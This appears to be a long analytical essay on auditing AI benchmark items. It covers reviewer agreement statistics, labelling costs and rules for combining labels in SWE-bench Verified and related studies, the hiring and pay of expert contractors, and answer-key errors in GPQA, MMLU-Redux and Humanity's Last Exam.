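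That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The team labelled only 25 items in the first week, and with so few, one extra disagreement lowers alpha by roughly 0.1. The projects changed from week to week, and so did the share of defective items, which itself affects alpha. OpenAI's engineers were also mostly unfamiliar with their projects, yet they agreed about tests slightly more than this team did in its best week. Familiarity probably helps, but seven weekly figures are too few to measure by how much.

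All the labellers reported significant burnout. The researchers did not measure it, but they describe the work as mentally demanding and unrewarding. They decided that the labels were not worth the effort and turned to automation. They had reason to favour that outcome, since the paper presents their own tool as the solution, but their weekly agreement figures for the issue text are no worse than the alpha they calculated for OpenAI's engineers.

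OpenAI had a much larger team, an entry test and more training material, while this team had research degrees and regular meetings. Both had low agreement, so it seems unlikely that either one simply hired the wrong people.

### What the original campaign cost

Bhatia and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's engineers spent 2,265 hours on the 1,699 items, at a cost of about $170,000. They assumed 20 minutes per person per item, a figure they attribute to OpenAI, and $75 an hour, a typical rate for senior engineers on the freelance marketplace Upwork.

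In their calculation, three engineers label every item, and a moderator then reads their reasons, decides on a final label and takes as long as they did. But OpenAI describes a filter that takes the most severe of the three ratings, which a computer can apply without a moderator. A later article, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, likewise describes three experts reviewing each problem independently.

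With three people per item instead of four, the estimate falls to 1,699 hours and about $127,000, or $75 per item. But the assumed 20 minutes per review may be too low. The replication took 882 hours to produce 1,680 labels, an average of about 32 minutes each. At that pace, OpenAI's 5,097 reviews would have taken about 2,680 hours and cost about $201,000.

None of these figures includes the entry test, the feedback to candidates or the time OpenAI's own staff spent. The latest version of *SPICE* keeps the estimate of 2,265 hours but omits the $170,000 figure and its calculation. It still gives the price of labelling 1,000 items by hand as about $100,000, which includes the same fourth person and would be $75,000 for three people.

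### What each combining rule keeps

Reviewers disagree about a third or more of the items, so the rule for combining their labels largely determines which items stay in the benchmark. To illustrate the trade-off with invented rates, suppose that 400 of 1,000 items are defective, and that each reviewer catches 60% of the defective items and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. Suppose also that reviewers make these errors independently of one another.

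If one flag from any of three reviewers removes an item, a defective item stays in only when all three miss it, which has a 6.4% chance (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). A sound item stays in only when all three clear it, which has a 51.2% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The table compares this rule with three others.

| An item goes if it has a flag from | Items removed | Sound items among them | Items kept | Defective items among them |
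| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The only reviewer | 360 | 120 | 640 | 160 (25%) |
| Any one of three | 667 | 293 | 333 | 26 (8%) |
| At least two of three | 322 | 62 | 678 | 141 (21%) |
| All three | 91 | 5 | 909 | 314 (35%) |

The strict rule gives the cleanest benchmark but discards almost half of the sound items. A majority vote discards only about a tenth of them but leaves more than five times as many defects as the strict rule. Compared with a single reviewer, a majority vote costs three times as much and gives a barely cleaner benchmark, though it keeps more sound items.

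The strict rule removes 67% of the items in this example, close to OpenAI's 68.3%, even though only 40% are defective. The counts and alphas above imply that a majority rule would have flagged the tests of about 38% of OpenAI's items, compared with the 61% that at least one engineer flagged. For the issue text, it would have flagged between 12% and 14%, compared with 38%.

OpenAI could use the strict rule because it had 1,699 candidates and needed only 500. A team with 300 hand-written tasks might prefer to keep the sound ones and send every disputed item to another person. In a 2026 campaign, OpenAI had five engineers review each task and escalate their disagreements.

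The imaginary reviewers would agree on 62% of the items and have an alpha of 0.17. Applying the strict rule to their labels would still produce a benchmark in which 92% of the items are sound. If only 5% of the original items had been defective, the same reviewers, with the same skill, would have had an alpha of 0.04. A low alpha therefore does not by itself mean that the resulting benchmark is bad, as long as the reviewers' errors are independent.

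### Faults that all three reviewers miss

Real reviewers' errors are not fully independent, because some faults are hard for everyone to see. Suppose that, in the invented example, 100 of the 400 defective items have a kind of fault that no reviewer recognises, and everything else stays the same.

Every rule now keeps those 100 items. Under the strict rule, 119 of the 426 items kept are defective, or 28%, up from 8%. Under a majority vote, 206 of the 743 items kept are defective, also 28%. Both rules do worse, and the strict rule no longer produces a cleaner benchmark than the majority vote, though it still discards nearly half of the sound items. The strict rule did well before because each defect had three separate chances of being caught. Reviewers who share a blind spot provide only one chance, however many of them there are.

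OpenAI's labels for the tests allow a rough check of how independent its engineers were. A simple model assumes that every item is either sound or defective, and that all engineers have the same error rates and err independently. To match the observed pattern of flags, splits and clearances, about 40% of the items would have to be defective, and each engineer would have to catch roughly three-quarters of those and wrongly flag about one sound item in seven. At these rates, all three engineers would miss the same defect in fewer than 20 of the 1,699 items.

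Yet after checking for unstated error messages, *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* removed 148 of the 660 items whose tests all three engineers had cleared. Even if three-quarters of those removals were wrong, the remaining 37 would be about twice the most we would expect if the engineers' errors were independent. The check also covered only one kind of fault.

Alpha does not reveal errors that the engineers share, because when three of them overlook the same fault, their labels match and count as agreement. The form they filled in also made them all likely to miss tests that are too weak, since it had no question about them.

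### Agreement in other benchmarks

Three studies from 2026 report agreement among experts who checked other kinds of items. In *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), competitive programmers judged whether AI-generated programming problems were valid. In *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), annotators accepted or rejected worked solutions to Earth-science tasks that require dozens of steps with scientific software. In *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026), experienced annotators checked automatically generated questions that combine looking up facts with a calculation.

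| Study | Items compared | Raw agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zheng and colleagues | 113 | 92.3% | Not given |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 | 88.0% | 0.694 (Cohen's kappa) |
| Lee and colleagues | 159 | 76.1% | 0.30 (alpha) |

The highest agreement figure is the least informative, because reviewers who accept almost every problem will agree on most of them by default. Zheng and colleagues recruited five programmers rated at least 2100 on the contest site Codeforces (Master level or above), who judged 98.2% of the problems valid. Two people who each rejected a random 2% of the problems without reading them would agree 96% of the time, more often than the experts did.

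It is also unclear which labels were compared to get the 92.3% figure. Each review took 10 to 20 minutes and the whole study took a little over 30 hours, which is enough for about one review of each of the 113 problems. Five reviews of each would have taken at least 94 hours. 92.3% of 113 is also not a whole number. The experts may well have agreed closely on a smaller set of problems, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm this.

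The result from Nguyen and colleagues is stronger. Their annotators disagreed on only 6 of 50 items, and neither verdict was rare enough to make agreement easy. With six disagreements, a kappa of 0.694 is possible only if one annotator gave the less common verdict 16 times and the other gave it 10 times. The same annotator was therefore stricter in all six disagreements.

These annotators worked from a list of specific conditions, which probably helped them agree. For example, they checked that a tool's output supported every number in the solution and that the answer had the required format. The kappa estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 50 items. Each additional disagreement would have lowered it by about 0.05, and six would have lowered it to roughly 0.4, close to the alpha for OpenAI's engineers on tests.

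One of the two explanations Lee and colleagues offer for their alpha of 0.30 is that errors were rare, at 20% to 25% of the questions, so a few borderline judgements change alpha a lot. For example, two annotators agreed on 69% of the questions in both biochemistry and finance, but alpha was 0.10 in biochemistry and 0.36 in finance. The published statistics imply that both annotators rejected only 2 of the 32 biochemistry questions, compared with 9 of the 39 in finance.

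These annotators had a much lower alpha than those of Nguyen and colleagues because they disagreed on 24% of the items instead of 12%. The rarity of rejections does not explain the gap, because chance agreement was similar in both studies. About 23% of these annotators' verdicts were rejections, and the less common verdict made up 26% in the Earth-science study. If these annotators had disagreed on 12% of the items, their alpha would have been about 0.66.

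Their other explanation is that many questions called for a personal judgement. Lee and colleagues sorted all 38 disagreements by cause. In 33 of them, the dispute was over whether the AI model that wrote the question had distorted a fact, whether the question was ambiguous, or both. Only 4 came from outdated data, which anyone can check against the source. In one typical problem, a database recorded that a chemical had been found in an organism, but the question described it as "produced by" that organism. Readers will disagree about whether this is an acceptable loose paraphrase or a false statement.

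The first author then checked every annotation against the original sources, recorded a reason and gave a final verdict. This gives each question a single label, but it also makes the benchmark depend on how loose a paraphrase the first author, who had helped to build it, would accept.

### Reviewer error or ambiguous items

When two engineers label an item differently, one may have made a mistake, or both may have understood the item but applied different standards. A benchmark builder can reduce mistakes with more reviewers, more time and better training, but these won't resolve a difference in standards.

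OpenAI's veto is based on the assumption that reviewers disagree because some of them miss faults, and several findings support that view. In the replication, agreement was higher on a project the team had studied than on one it did not understand, as one would expect if people miss faults for lack of knowledge. In the study by Lee and colleagues, alpha was lowest in biochemistry, where the annotators were not specialists and 7 of the 10 disagreements concerned biomedical relationships.

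Engineers also treated the same fault differently in different items. In django-15869, from the web framework Django, the task is to deprecate a template filter named `length_is`. The engineers rejected its test because it requires a warning with exact wording that the issue does not give. But in many of the 148 items that the later researchers removed, three other engineers had apparently accepted a test with the same kind of requirement. If the requirement is a fault in django-15869, at least some of those acceptances were oversights.

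Much of the disagreement may well also reflect real ambiguity. Oliva and colleagues came to see both ratings as inherently subjective, and they cite earlier research in which developers disagreed about what good code is. Their team spent a week on calibration and then met at least weekly for seven weeks. If slips and misread instructions had caused most of the disagreement, those meetings should have removed much of it, and alpha should have risen steadily. It didn't, although the constant change of projects may have hidden some progress.

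Reviewers can also be more or less strict in applying the rubric's cutoff between "unusual" and "perfectly reasonable" solutions. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, one annotator was consistently stricter than the other.

Reviewers agree much more when the question is narrower. The two researchers who cleaned the labels for *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* worked on the same sort of material that had divided OpenAI's engineers, but they only had to decide whether an item showed one of two specific faults. Their decisions had a Cohen's kappa of 0.928. The narrow question also meant that they would find only the faults they had already thought of.

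The two readings probably apply in different proportions to the two questions OpenAI asked. Whether a hidden test requires a name or message that the issue never mentions is mostly a matter of fact, which fits the higher alpha for tests. An engineer who overlooked the requirement can see it once somebody points to the line, so a lone objection to a test is often worth acting on.

How much vagueness an experienced engineer should tolerate in a bug report is more a matter of opinion, and all three engineers rejected the issue text in only 4% of the items. A split vote on the text may still be informative, because if one competent engineer in three can't tell what a bug report requires, some capable solvers will probably misread it too. It is reasonable to remove such an item, rewrite its text, or keep it with a note of the split.

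OpenAI's published explanations could be used to test whether the engineers disagreed because some had overlooked something or because they applied different standards. The engineers would read their colleagues' reasons and then relabel the items on which they had split. Most of those who had overlooked something would change their labels, whereas disagreements over standards would persist. The engineers would have to record their new labels privately, because some people give way in open discussion without being convinced.

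An even better way to check the hidden tests is to write a second correct solution, different from the gold patch, and run the tests on it. If it fails, the reviewers can argue about that particular patch instead of relying on opinions about what a test might reject. Having engineers write such solutions by hand would have multiplied the cost of the 2024 campaign, but AI agents produced them in large numbers once they were good enough to attempt every item many times.

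## 2025 and 2026: hiring, paying and supervising expert reviewers

A rule for combining labels works only if the reviewers are competent and have read the items. Benchmark builders try to ensure this through hiring, pay and checks on the work, but few item audits describe these arrangements in detail. Most of the public evidence comes from data labelling, where workers write or rate the text that companies use to train models. Benchmark builders can hire from the same firms, but judging a benchmark item takes longer and needs more technical skill. We therefore can't use reports of misconduct among labellers to estimate how common it is among engineers who audit items.

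### Where the reviewers come from

Some benchmark builders use their own engineers, who know what the benchmark is for and don't need their identities verified. But a builder has few of them, and they may be slow to find fault with items they selected themselves. Another option is a small full-time team. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used three annotators for a benchmark of 489 coding tasks.

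An outsourcing firm can supply many people at once, including specialists. For *Multi-SWE-bench*, ByteDance recruited 68 annotators through outsourcing and based the number of annotators for each of seven programming languages on the amount of work involved.

Expert marketplaces keep a standing pool of contractors. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese version of a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, describes one such marketplace, Mercor. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, and it moved into training data when AI developers kept asking it for experts. Mercor now claims that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Surge AI and Scale AI, which owns the platform Outlier, sell similar services.

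A contractor whom the feature calls Katya joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", paused the project two days after Katya started and cancelled it a few days later. Hiding the customer's identity could make an audit fairer, because reviewers who don't know whose benchmark they are judging have less reason to go easy on it. But it also prevents them from asking the builder about unclear rubric questions. Sudden cancellations probably harm audits more than simple labelling, because a replacement reviewer has to learn the codebase from scratch.

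A builder also has to consider who owns the supplier. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was ending its work with Scale AI in June 2025, days after Meta had invested billions of dollars in Scale and hired its founder. OpenAI said that it was already winding the work down and that Scale had met only a small fraction of its data needs.

Confidentiality matters especially in item audits because reviewers see the gold patches and hidden tests. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale managed client projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider found 85 such documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google. If a supplier handled hidden tests this way, the tests could end up in a model's training data.

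### Pay and time per item

Mercor has paid $70 to $150 an hour for software engineering work, according to its *Technical Expert* listing. Its recruitment page, *Explore open AI roles for software engineers*, advertises $80 to $200. The company claims an average of $86 across all fields (Fortune, 2026). Outlier has offered $30 to $50 an hour for expert work that includes coding, according to an AFP report reposted by Casilli (*New Report by AFP*). A survey of data workers by the American union CWA found a median wage of $15 an hour.

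Guan and colleagues' annotators completed about one task an hour. At that pace, reviewing each item in a 500-item benchmark three times would take 1,500 hours. At $70 to $150 an hour, that would cost $105,000 to $225,000, before any marketplace fee or supervision costs. The 2025 re-analysis assumed $75 an hour for OpenAI's engineers, which is near the bottom of that hourly range.

Some work pays by the task instead. *Technical Expert*, a Mercor listing copied on the job board aitrainer.work, offers engineers $105 per task for work such as reviewing AI-written code. At that rate and the pace of the team that replicated OpenAI's campaign, an engineer would earn $315 an hour for a 20-minute review, but about $39 an hour for a 40-minute review that followed two hours of learning an unfamiliar project. Reviewers would therefore earn the least per hour on unfamiliar projects, where they most need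 to slow down.

American crowdsourcing platforms generally pay when workers submit a task, while Chinese ones often wait until it has passed a quality check, according to the Australian research centre ADM+S. Paying on submission rewards speed, and a check before payment discourages careless work. But the check also gives reviewers a reason to write whatever they think the checker will accept, and they go unpaid if the checker wrongly rejects their work.

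Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but gives reviewers a reason to work slowly, so companies set time limits. The evidence on time limits comes from general labelling. In the CWA survey, more than half of the workers who had a time estimate for their tasks felt it was often too short for accurate work. In a Guardian report quoted by Casilli (2025) in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, a worker who rated Google's AI products through an outsourcing firm had 10 minutes for each task and described anxiety and panic attacks. An engineer could hardly read one SWE-bench pull request and its surrounding code properly in 10 minutes.

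Irregular work adds to fatigue. After losing the earlier project, Katya accepted a new one on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep. The same feature, quoted in Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), describes workers swapping tips on staying awake because nobody would tell them how long the tasks would last. Item audits can exhaust people under better conditions too, as the burnout in the replication showed. Guan and colleagues limited their annotators to eight hours a day.

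### Credentials, entry tests and training

For *Multi-SWE-bench*, annotators needed at least two years' experience in the relevant programming language and a related bachelor's degree. Guan and colleagues' annotators had similar qualifications, including over two years of Python experience. These requirements exclude people who clearly cannot do the work, but a Python developer may still know nothing about the project whose tests they have to judge.

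Credentials help only if somebody checks them. Scale AI ran a programme of supposed experts for Google from March 2023 to April 2024 that attracted large numbers of spammers, according to an Inc. magazine investigation summarised in Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Former contractors said that many workers lacked the advanced degrees the tasks called for and that nobody ran background checks. Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything reached customers.

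Even a genuine credential may belong to someone other than the person doing the work. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as sellers and buyers of Outlier accounts. One trader started opening an account using a reporter's Spanish phone number and an internet connection that appeared to be in Spain. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. Other people offered to do the tasks on a European's account for a share of the pay. The reporters also paid $100 for an account they never received, so some of the offers are scams. But several workers described tasks they had done on other people's accounts, and some sent screenshots.

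Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports that Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to AI-training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content.

An entry test, such as the one OpenAI set on real items in 2024, measures skill directly. Applicants for Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a listing for less specialised work at $50 to $60 an hour, submit a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and complete a short paid assessment. A test on real items is probably the better guide to how someone will review, but someone else can take it on a borrowed account, and it doesn't measure how careful a reviewer will be once the work becomes routine.

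Training then corrects misunderstandings of the rubric. ByteDance's annotators had a one-hour session on the task and its quality standards, and discussion channels where they could raise difficult cases as they worked. Such channels help reviewers treat similar cases alike, though a wrong ruling can spread to everyone who follows it. Training should also be paid, or reviewers have a reason to skim it. A lawsuit against Surge AI alleges that the company required unpaid training, according to a news report reposted by AI Compendium (2025). Surge called the suit "without merit".

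### Hidden items with known answers

Supervisors can mix items with settled answers into each reviewer's work and count how many the reviewer gets right. This exposes people who don't read the items. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that a contractor who had rated outputs for various AI companies admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

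ByteDance ran a related check on *Multi-SWE-bench*. Fourteen of its own engineers, about one for every five annotators, wrote reference answers and verified that the outsourced labels for each language were at least 80% accurate. The paper does not define accuracy or give the number of reference answers, but it publishes the annotators' ratings. Annotators rated the issue text and the tests from 0 to 3, with 3 the best (the reverse of OpenAI's scale), and an item needed at least a 2 on both. The percentages below cover the 2,383 items in which annotators found no other serious problem.

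| Language | Items | Issue text acceptable (2 or 3) | Issue text given a 3 | Tests acceptable (2 or 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Java | 146 | 97% | 67% | 90% |
| TypeScript | 382 | 84% | 52% | 72% |
| JavaScript | 586 | 99% | 97% | 61% |
| Go | 579 | 97% | 50% | 75% |
| Rust | 328 | 93% | 42% | 78% |
| C | 200 | 97% | 40% | 66% |
| C++ | 162 | 96% | 37% | 83% |

If accuracy meant giving the same pass or fail as the reference answer, and the reference answers had about the same mix of passes and fails as these marks, an annotator who passed every issue text unread would have been at least 84% accurate in every language. Passing all the tests unread would have met the 80% threshold in Java and C++. When defects are rare, separate counts of the defective items a reviewer catches and the sound items the reviewer rejects are more useful than overall accuracy, and the hidden items should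 include plenty of defective ones to make those counts possible.

The share of top marks also differs suspiciously between languages. JavaScript annotators gave 97% of issue texts the top mark of 3, while C++ annotators gave it to only 37%. Most of the JavaScript items that ByteDance kept come from a single project, Svelte, whose bug reports may be unusually clear. But the groups may also have used the scale differently. Applying a threshold to each language separately would not correct that if the engineers who wrote the reference answers differed in the same way.

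The "known" answer may also be open to dispute. If one of OpenAI's engineers had written the answer key for the tests, an equally good colleague would have matched it on only about 72% of items and failed an 80% threshold. A builder who dismissed reviewers for failing would lose competent people who applied a different standard, and agreement among the rest would rise because they shared the key-writer's views.

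The answer key can also be plainly wrong. A team that took its key from the 2024 campaign would mark down any reviewer who spotted the fault in the pylint item.

It is safer to use items whose answers anyone can confirm, such as a test that rejects a patch known to be correct. But those tend to be the clearer cases, so they don't show how well someone judges a vague bug report. Short checks are also unreliable. With 20 hidden items and a pass mark of 80%, a reviewer who is right 85% of the time has a 17% chance of failing, and one who is right 70% of the time has a 24% chance of passing. At an hour per item, those 20 items would cost $1,400 to $3,000 per reviewer at Mercor's rates.

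### Overlapping reviews, written reasons and chatbots

Assigning an item to more than one person catches many individual slips. ByteDance collected two labels per item, or about 72 per annotator. After each pair agreed on a joint label, only 5% of the issue texts and 28% of the tests in the table above failed. The majority-rule estimates for OpenAI's campaign were 12% to 14% for issue texts and 38% for tests. The projects differed, so ByteDance may simply have started with cleaner items, but some annotators may also have dropped sound objections during the discussion. Comparing the labels from before and after the discussion would show how often that happened.

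Assigning two reviewers to the same item is much less useful if both ask the same chatbot. Their labels may match because one model produced both, which would raise the campaign's agreement figures.

In 2024, OpenAI required reviewers to give written reasons. These offer less protection against careless reviewing now that a chatbot can write them in seconds. The reporting on this also comes from AI training work. Contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox that colleagues regularly lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, which employed two of those contractors, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

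An internal document that Cox obtained tells the people who check this work not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion, and must judge the overall pattern without telling the worker which signs raised suspicion. These signs can also mislead, because a fast reviewer may be experienced and a stilted writer may be working in a second language. According to Landymore, Scale AI's supervisors were earlier advised to run entries through the detector ZeroGPT.

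Using AI in an item audit can be legitimate. The replication team had AI-written introductions to each project, and Guan and colleagues gave AI-written analysis to the two graduate researchers who sorted disagreements between their graders. A campaign therefore needs to state which uses it allows. It can also ask for evidence that others can run, such as a correct patch that the hidden tests reject. Such a patch is useful even if a chatbot wrote it, but someone still has to confirm that it is correct.

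### Spot checks, adjudication and removal

A spot check costs less than a full second review. Guan and colleagues used one to check their three annotators, who reviewed 946 verdicts that an AI judge had given on the work of coding agents. The annotators compared each verdict with the issue text, the gold patch, the agent's submission and the execution logs. At one verdict an hour and eight hours a day, three people would need about 39 working days. Their task differed from an item audit because they did not assess whether the benchmark items were fair.

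A second researcher then reviewed 48 of the 946 cases blind and found one discrepancy. That rules out widespread carelessness, but the sample is too small to show that errors were rare. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate extends to about 11%, or roughly 100 of the 946 cases.

Guan and colleagues' annotators matched the AI judge's scores for complete software tasks exactly on 99.1% of 2,903 ratings. OpenAI's engineers agreed with one another far less, but many of the questions Guan and colleagues asked can be answered from execution logs. The annotators also had to flag places where the judge had scored too high or too low, so they must have seen its scores at some stage, which may have biased them towards agreeing with it. A spot check by someone who had seen neither set of scores would test for this.

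ByteDance's method provides a second opinion on every item but doubles the reviewing time, while this spot check added about 5% to it. A builder could combine them by having two people review items that are hard or likely to be defective, and spot-checking the rest.

Adjudication deals with the disagreements these checks reveal. At Mercor, Katya's tasks went to other workers for further review. An adjudicator can correct an oversight that one reviewer points out, but can find a fault that every reviewer missed only if some of the items they agreed on also go to adjudication.

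Removing weak reviewers limits further damage, but only if the evidence against them is good. According to Landymore, Scale AI's memos told staff to reject or remove contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan. That would have excluded honest workers, while some of the spammers Scale had caught returned by disguising their location. Bitter (2026) reports in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* that contractors in Uber's AI-training business complained of opaque dismissals. Reviewers who don't know why they were dismissed cannot point out that the answer key was wrong. The builder also has to recheck a dismissed reviewer's earlier items, because their labels remain in the data.

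### When the auditor sells data

The firm that employs the reviewers may have a conflict of interest that checks on individual reviewers don't address. Mercor sells training data written by experts, offers engineers for grading work and publishes a benchmark called APEX. Its *A benchmark map of the US economy*, an index of 29 benchmarks, assesses how much of the American economy other groups' tests cover. Such a firm may gain customers if a competitor's benchmark looks defective, and lose them if its own does. The same conflict arises when one data seller audits the items in another's benchmark, as Datacurve did with Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro.

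Findings can be correct even when the auditor has a conflict of interest. If the auditor publishes a correct patch that the hidden test rejects, anyone can run the test to confirm it. The conflict has more influence on which items the auditor examines, how much vagueness it tolerates and whether it counts borderline cases as defects. A firm could reduce that influence by drawing the sample at random, fixing the rubric in advance and mixing in items from its own benchmark without telling the reviewers which are which. It could also publish its judgement of every item and let the rival's engineers respond before it announces a total.

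## 2025 and 2026: expert audits of exam questions

In an exam-style benchmark, a grader, usually a program or another AI model, marks a response right if its final answer matches the answer key. An expert can therefore audit an item by solving it without seeing the key and then comparing their answer with it. OpenAI's 2024 coding campaign did not include this blind check. The most serious fault is a wrong key, because correct responses are then marked wrong. Questions can also be ambiguous or leave out an assumption that the answer depends on.

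### GPQA: specialists answer each other's questions

Rein and colleagues used blind solving to help build GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry published in 2023. One specialist wrote a question with four options. A second specialist in the same field answered and criticised it, and the writer revised it. A third specialist then answered the revised version. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried to answer it, with free use of the web. Each question took roughly two hours of paid time at nearly $100 an hour, and the whole set cost about $120,000.

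Before any filtering, the specialists chose the keyed answer 65% of the time. They later acknowledged a clear mistake in about a quarter of the other cases, and discounting those mistakes raises the figure to 74%. The outsiders chose the keyed answer 34% of the time, despite spending over 30 minutes per question on average, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The remaining 26% of the specialists' answers is closer to an upper limit on flawed questions than an estimate, because a specialist can get a fair question wrong without recognising the mistake.

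AI developers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both specialists chose the keyed answer, or if one chose it and the other admitted a clear mistake. Most of the outsiders also had to get it wrong. The specialist requirement removes most wrong keys, since a specialist who correctly solves a question with a wrong key will disagree with the key. Two specialists guessing at random among four options would both choose the keyed answer only one time in 16.

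Some faults still got through. The writer revised each question only once, so the last specialist's complaints came too late to be addressed. In one physics question, that specialist pointed out an error in the wording, and an outside physicist later found another in a formula. The physicist could still identify the option marked correct because it met general conditions that any correct answer must satisfy. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of correct and deliberately flawed solutions, kept 191 of the 198 Diamond questions and noted that an original reviewer had doubted the answers to several.

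Wrong keys are probably rare in the subset, though. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard in September 2026 was 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. If a large share of the keys were wrong, a model could score that high only if it had memorised them or could predict the writers' mistakes.

### MMLU-Redux: relabelling questions already in use

MMLU is an older multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), researchers from the University of Edinburgh and elsewhere created MMLU-Redux by having 5,700 of its questions re-annotated by hand, an average of 100 per subject. Annotators first judged whether the question and its options were clear. They then checked whether the keyed answer was right, whether another option was also right, and whether any option was right.

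In virology, 57% of the analysed questions contained errors. The error rate across all of MMLU cannot be that high, because leading models now score above 90%, which would be very hard if many answer keys were wrong. But an acceptable average error rate can hide a subject whose scores are nearly worthless. Anyone using the virology questions alone, for example to judge how much a model knows about dangerous viruses, would have been badly misled.

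### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a much harder test than MMLU, partly because of the high scores on MMLU. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first described it in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need an exact short answer.

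Before a person reviewed a question, the organisers tested it on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question passed only if every model answered it incorrectly, except that one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews and helped the contributor improve it. In a second round, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions. Reviewers mainly checked whether a question followed the guidelines and, according to Phan and colleagues, did not have to verify the full solution if that would take more than five minutes. GPQA had required two specialists to answer each question and allowed each specialist about 15 minutes per question.

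The organisers knew this was a weakness and offered rewards for error reports after release. But the questions had already passed through a filter that was more likely to keep those with wrong answer keys.

### Why selecting for failure concentrates wrong keys

A question with a correct answer key passed the first filter only if it was too hard for the models. An easy question could pass if its key was wrong, because the models' correct answers would not match the key. Ambiguous questions could pass for a similar reason, since a model could give a defensible answer that differed from the contributor's.

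The effect can be large even if few contributors make mistakes. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key and all of these passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 27%. With errors in 3% of the attempts, the share would still be 16%.

These figures are only illustrative. Contributors could try several versions of one question, so 70,000 attempts do not mean 70,000 separate questions. Some wrong keys would match a common model mistake, and human reviewers probably caught others. But using stronger models in the filter makes the problem worse, because they remove more of the sound questions and leave the wrongly keyed ones.

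The rewards may have added to it. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question. A contributor whose question the models could answer had good reason to edit it and try again. An edit could succeed by making the question harder, but also by making it vaguer, perhaps without the contributor noticing. In a later audit, the organisers treated a low acceptance rate as a warning sign about a contributor's questions.

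After testing models on *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, its builders had experts audit 40 questions. Of the 20 that were hardest for the models, 16 needed revision or removal, compared with 5 of the other 20. But a question that models fail is not always faulty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which used a set of statistics exams, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong answer keys. The other questions were difficult, depended on an image or referred to another question.

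Wrong answer keys had little visible effect when HLE was released. If 20% of the keys are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 80%, and o1 scored only 8%, far below that limit.

### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) while testing an agent on its biology and chemistry questions. In July 2025 it published an audit of the 321 text-only questions in those fields. It used an agent to search for published evidence on the answers and had outside experts assess them. It concluded that published research contradicted 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

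The margin of 3.7 points equals one standard error for a sample of about 150 questions, so the experts probably judged a sample rather than all 321. The usual 95% interval would extend up to 7 points either way.

Before release, the organisers had run their own audits, for which they recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. Organisers, question authors and auditors then discussed each apparent error until they agreed. After the first round, the organisers removed or revised questions with similar faults, then audited a new sample. The journal version gives 200 questions per round, whereas the preprint gives 300. The final estimate of the disagreement rate across the public set was 15.4%.

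After FutureHouse's audit, several experts reviewed a subset of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and the questions' authors could answer objections. The disagreement rate was about 18%. It would have been 25% if a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

| Estimate | Questions | Who judged them | What counted against a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29% | Text-only biology and chemistry | A literature-searching agent and outside experts | Published research contradicts the answer |
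| 15.4% | Sample from all subjects | Students, then organisers and question authors | An objection that survived discussion |
| About 18% | Biology, chemistry and health | Several experts, with replies from authors | Disagreement left after the full review |
| 25% | The same subset as the 18% | The same experts | One expert's dissent |

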